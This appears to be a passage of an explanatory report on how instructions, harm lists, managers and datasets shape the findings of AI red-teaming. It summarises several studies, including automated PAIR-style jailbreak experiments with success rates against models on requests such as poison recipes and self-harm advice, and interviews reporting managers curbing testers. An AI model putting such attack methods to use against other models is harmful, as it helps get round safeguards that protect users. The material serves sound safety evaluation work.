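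Changes in a company's ranking of harms would provide better evidence. The ranking would be a much more plausible cause if a company moved a harm down its list and its models then became worse on that harm but not on others, while competitors' models did not become worse on it. Persuasion comes close to such a case, because OpenAI dropped it from its list in the same year that Google DeepMind added manipulation. But in FAR.AI's tests of attempts at persuasion, OpenAI's models improved and Google's became worse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rankings determined results.

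These results cover one harm at two companies, and ordinary refusal training under a usage policy may have influenced them more than either company's list of severe risks did.

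## How instructions to red teamers change what they find

A company that puts a harm on its list still has to tell its red teamers what to look for. The instructions may be one sentence or several hundred words long, and published reports don't always include them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording matters. The title refers to the framing effect, a finding in psychology that people often answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented.

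### Thirteen ways that instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 exercises and methods. People did the red teaming in 38 of them and programs in 190. The researchers grouped the differences between the instructions under thirteen headings:

| Heading | Range |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one named area such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
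| Examples | None, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or a set of categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | None required, or a professional licence |
| Target | A text chatbot, or an agent already in use |
| Rules of conduct | Limits on what testers may do, or orders to ignore ethics |
| Role | Writing prompts only, or separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting |
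| Judging success | A yes or no afterwards, or a score that guides the next attempt |
| Format of findings | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a set number of attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester alone |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to help make AI safer |

Human red teamers often work under limits, such as a ban on deleting data, while red-teaming programs are often told that no law or ethical rule applies, probably because the attacking model might otherwise refuse. Two exercises can therefore test the same system for the same harm under very different instructions.

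### Forty-five sets of instructions

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions as templates. They came from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. All five were written for people. A language model then rewrote each template for nine targets, made up of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail:

| Harm | General | Middle | Specific |
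|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over one's decisions, identity or work | Misuse of intellectual property | Copying a long passage from a named novel |
| Physical | Injury or damage to property | Loss of life | Instructions for making a named poison |
| Psychological | Damage to mental health | Self-harm | Advice on one method of self-harm |

This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did the rewriting and wrote 100 attacks for each set. Its first attempts failed, so the researchers added a published method called PAIR, in which the attacker revises a prompt over several rounds. They ran the attacks against five models with public weights, and 20,812 of the 22,500 runs gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

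The attacker and its method never changed, so a difference in results between two sets of instructions could not come from one tester being more skilled than another.

### What raised and lowered the success rate

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | General 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
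| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, but the sizes of the effects varied widely. General instructions produced about 22 more successes per 1,000 attacks than the middle level did. Instructions with examples produced 73 more per 1,000 than those without, an increase of about half.

Very specific instructions led to a higher success rate than the middle level only because of psychological harm, where the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For the other two harms, it fell at each step, from 19.2% to 15.3% overall for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. Each harm had only one specific request, so the rise depends on a single request about self-harm.

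The steps from general to more detailed instructions also change the subject, since copying a novel is not really a more detailed version of losing control over one's decisions. Some of the effect may therefore reflect how well models resist attacks on each subject. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, succeeded 13.9% of the time under the general instructions on physical harm, but 5.1% of the time when the instructions named loss of life.

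Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge, while long ones give it material for a convincing pretext. Medium-length instructions may restrict the attacker without helping it much. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Weaker evidence on examples and definitions

The researchers chose the harm and the level of detail for each set, but the template determined whether a set had examples or definitions. Only the Anthropic and UK AISI templates include examples, and only the Meta and UK AISI templates define harm. Each comparison is therefore between two templates and three others, and the templates also differ in purpose, tone and rules. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that some other feature of the templates could explain the results.

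Another problem is that the researchers labeled each instruction as having or lacking a definition based on its original template, but gave the rewriting model a definition of every harm. At least two of the printed rewritten instructions contain that definition, although their templates count as having none. The supposed effect of definitions also disappears for physical harm, where success rates are 13.8% with definitions and 13.3% without.

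This result is not yet a good reason for a company to delete definitions from its instructions. One explanation the researchers offer is that a formal definition may trigger a refusal. That could happen with a program, but a person paid to attack a chatbot is unlikely to refuse because the instructions define "hate speech".

### The frontier model

Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with an unnamed proprietary frontier model. As a target, it resisted more attacks than the open models did. The level of detail, examples and definitions still had significant effects on it, but length did not.

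The researchers also had the frontier model rewrite the templates and carry out the attacks, which succeeded more often than those of GLM-4.7-Flash. Detail and length again had significant effects. Examples and definitions had significant effects only after the researchers removed an adjustment for other differences between the templates. They removed it because examples and definitions never vary within a template, so the analysis can't easily separate their effects from those of the other differences. But without the adjustment, the result is weak evidence that the examples themselves caused the increase. Only the level of detail had a significant effect in every version of the analysis.

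Including the frontier model also makes the instructions look less important. Among the five open models, the odds of a successful attack typically changed by a factor of 1.31 when the model changed and 1.24 when the kind of harm changed. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as which model it tests. When they added the frontier model, the factor for changing the model rose to about 5.7, calculated from the variance they report. Better instructions can make a noticeable difference, but a much smaller one than switching between a well-protected model and a poorly protected one.

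### Successful attacks and kinds of harm

A success rate does not measure how many kinds of harm the attackers found. Suppose one team succeeds with 22 attacks out of 100, all versions of the same trick, and another succeeds with 14 out of 100 that reveal nine different problems. The first team has the higher success rate, but the company learns more from the second. Testers whose instructions include examples could easily end up repeating one trick, because they have a pattern to copy.

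Feffer and colleagues argue that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". They are probably right, since testers told to look for copyright violations are unlikely to report bad medical advice. But their experiment did not count distinct harms. Its attackers were also programs, and the researchers say such simulations can't replace studies of people.

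An older study with human attackers comes closer to measuring coverage. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a Google model. Each tester's instructions specified which rule of the safety policy to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group. Testers chose the topic themselves.

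The researchers then compared samples of these conversations with samples from two exercises that gave looser instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacking conference. They sorted the conversations into 20 groups by subject. Based on the published counts, the three largest subjects made up 56% of the guided conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Testers with looser instructions therefore did not search much more widely. Anthropic's testers mostly tried crime, other malicious requests and sexual stories, while those at DEF CON tried passwords, personal data and questions about how the model was trained.

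The comparison included a fourth set of conversations, in which ordinary users had flagged problems with a model's behaviour. Two subjects, everyday advice and software or image analysis, made up 44% of these but less than 1% of the conversations from the three red-teaming exercises. Many of the flagged answers were probably unhelpful rather than harmful, and the guided testers, unlike real users, could not upload files. Weidinger and colleagues also used existing data on different models instead of assigning testers at random. Even so, the gap is very large, and neither detailed nor loose instructions closed it.

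Detailed instructions let the researchers spread the attacks over combinations of race and gender. They found that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. Testers free to choose their own targets might not have produced enough conversations about each group to show this.

### Instructions from managers

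Red teamers also respond to unwritten instructions. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company testers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers.

Some red teamers had very narrow instructions. At one social media company, four people divided a list of keywords between them and checked whether the company's chatbot produced any. One of the four said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to make it repeat them. China's content standard requires such lists.

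Other limits came from managers. Red teaming usually began after the software was finished, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another said that leaders ordered his team to stop after it found a flaw in the basic design of a weather system. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

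A list can also become less useful when the defenders see it first. Ren and colleagues found that defending teams strengthened a system against the listed attacks in advance, and managers then told red teamers to invent something new. Fixing known problems is useful, but a good result on the list afterwards is weak evidence that the system can resist other attacks. Testers may also leave older attacks untested because they assume that somebody has dealt with them.

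When the researchers asked whom the work was meant to protect, participants gave vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers". The study had 17 participants, most of them in their twenties and more than half with under a year's experience, so it can't show how common these problems are. But it does show that the same written instructions could produce different findings at two companies if one manager wants problems found and the other wants the product released.

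### Where ready-made lists come from

A red team that doesn't want to use the developer's list of harms can take one from a public dataset. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse such datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is mainly about academic research.

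Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets and usually kept the definitions of harm that came with them. Some also filtered their data with automated classifiers, which added more definitions. Participants rarely questioned these definitions, although one removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

People who selected or built their own data had to rank harms themselves. One chose mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Another, who was building a dataset about stigma, asked people for examples and read papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. These choices may be sensible, but a company that uses such a dataset adopts them too, perhaps without knowing that one small team made them.

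One participant working from real conversations fixed 22 categories before testing began, while another read what users had done and then sorted it into six. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, fixed categories keep the work close to its goals but can miss unexpected harms, while categories drawn from the conversations can include those harms but depend more on the judgement of the person sorting them.

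The datasets also shared some gaps. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only with single prompts, not longer conversations. No participant had worked on red teaming with specialists from outside computer science, even though one pointed out that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

### Public exercises and other people's categories

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, start from the complaint that red teaming inside companies favours the developer's categories over those that users would name. They also think that most general lists of harms are too broad to guide a test in a particular place. Their answer is to open red teaming to the public, and they describe three exercises from 2024, all organised with the non-profit Humane Intelligence:

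- A national pilot with NIST, the US standards institute, enrolled 457 people. Any adult living in the United States could join. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers.
- A follow-up at CAMLIS, a security conference, drew its testers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot. Two teams attacked office software from four companies, looking for six kinds of risk from NIST's guidance on generative AI. They also assessed how useful that guidance was for red teaming.
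- An exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

These designs brought in people whom a company would probably not have hired, and the Singapore exercise covered languages that get little attention in most tests. But the designs only partly address the complaint about categories. In the two American exercises, the organisers chose the harms before the public arrived, so participants worked from an official list instead of a company's. A participant could have reported a meal planner that encouraged an eating disorder as harmful advice, but had no obvious category for concerns about what the planner did with their health data.

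The CAMLIS teams had the chance to criticise the list they were using, which few red teamers get. The short paper by Kennedy and colleagues gives almost no results, so it doesn't show whether members of the public found harms that a company's own team would have missed.

### The developer's list, another list or none

Giving red teamers the developer's list is most justified for rare and severe harms. Few people exploring freely would spend three weeks checking whether a model can help someone obtain a pathogen. A finding on one of these harms can also delay a release. Reusing the list lets the company compare its models.

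The same list is a poor tool for finding what the developer forgot or got wrong. Testers who followed Meta's rule on romantic chats with children, for example, would have had nothing to report. A list from elsewhere can expose such mistakes because its writers did not share the developer's assumptions. But it may have gaps of its own, and it was not written for the product. Microsoft's red team avoids some of these problems by working out the possible harms from the product itself.

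Giving testers no list can turn up unexpected problems, but Weidinger and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it leads to broad coverage by itself. People return to attacks they know, especially if the organisers pay for each success. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend scenarios based on particular users and settings, with categories that specialists and the affected groups help to define. They reject both unguided search and generic lists. Their approach seems right for a product such as a chatbot aimed at teenagers, but it would be slow and expensive for a general model with a billion users.

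A company can give different testers different instructions. It could start with testers who know the product and its users but haven't seen the company's list of harms, then compare their findings with the list. Findings that don't fit could become new entries. Other testers could then work through the expanded list systematically, with enough attempts at each harm to make the results comparable. The order matters because people who have read the list can't easily forget it. The people who grade the results would still need definitions of the harms, whether or not the testers see them.

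None of these studies compared testers given the developer's list, an outside list and no list. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning human testers to the three groups, with the same model, pay and hours. Independent judges would then count the distinct harms each group found and rate how serious they were. A large developer could run this experiment as part of its normal testing before a release.

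Outsiders need to know what companies told their testers. A report of no serious findings on fraud means little if the instructions never mentioned money. Feffer and colleagues recommend that companies disclose their instructions, or describe them under the thirteen headings if they can't share the exact text. Such a description would take about a page.
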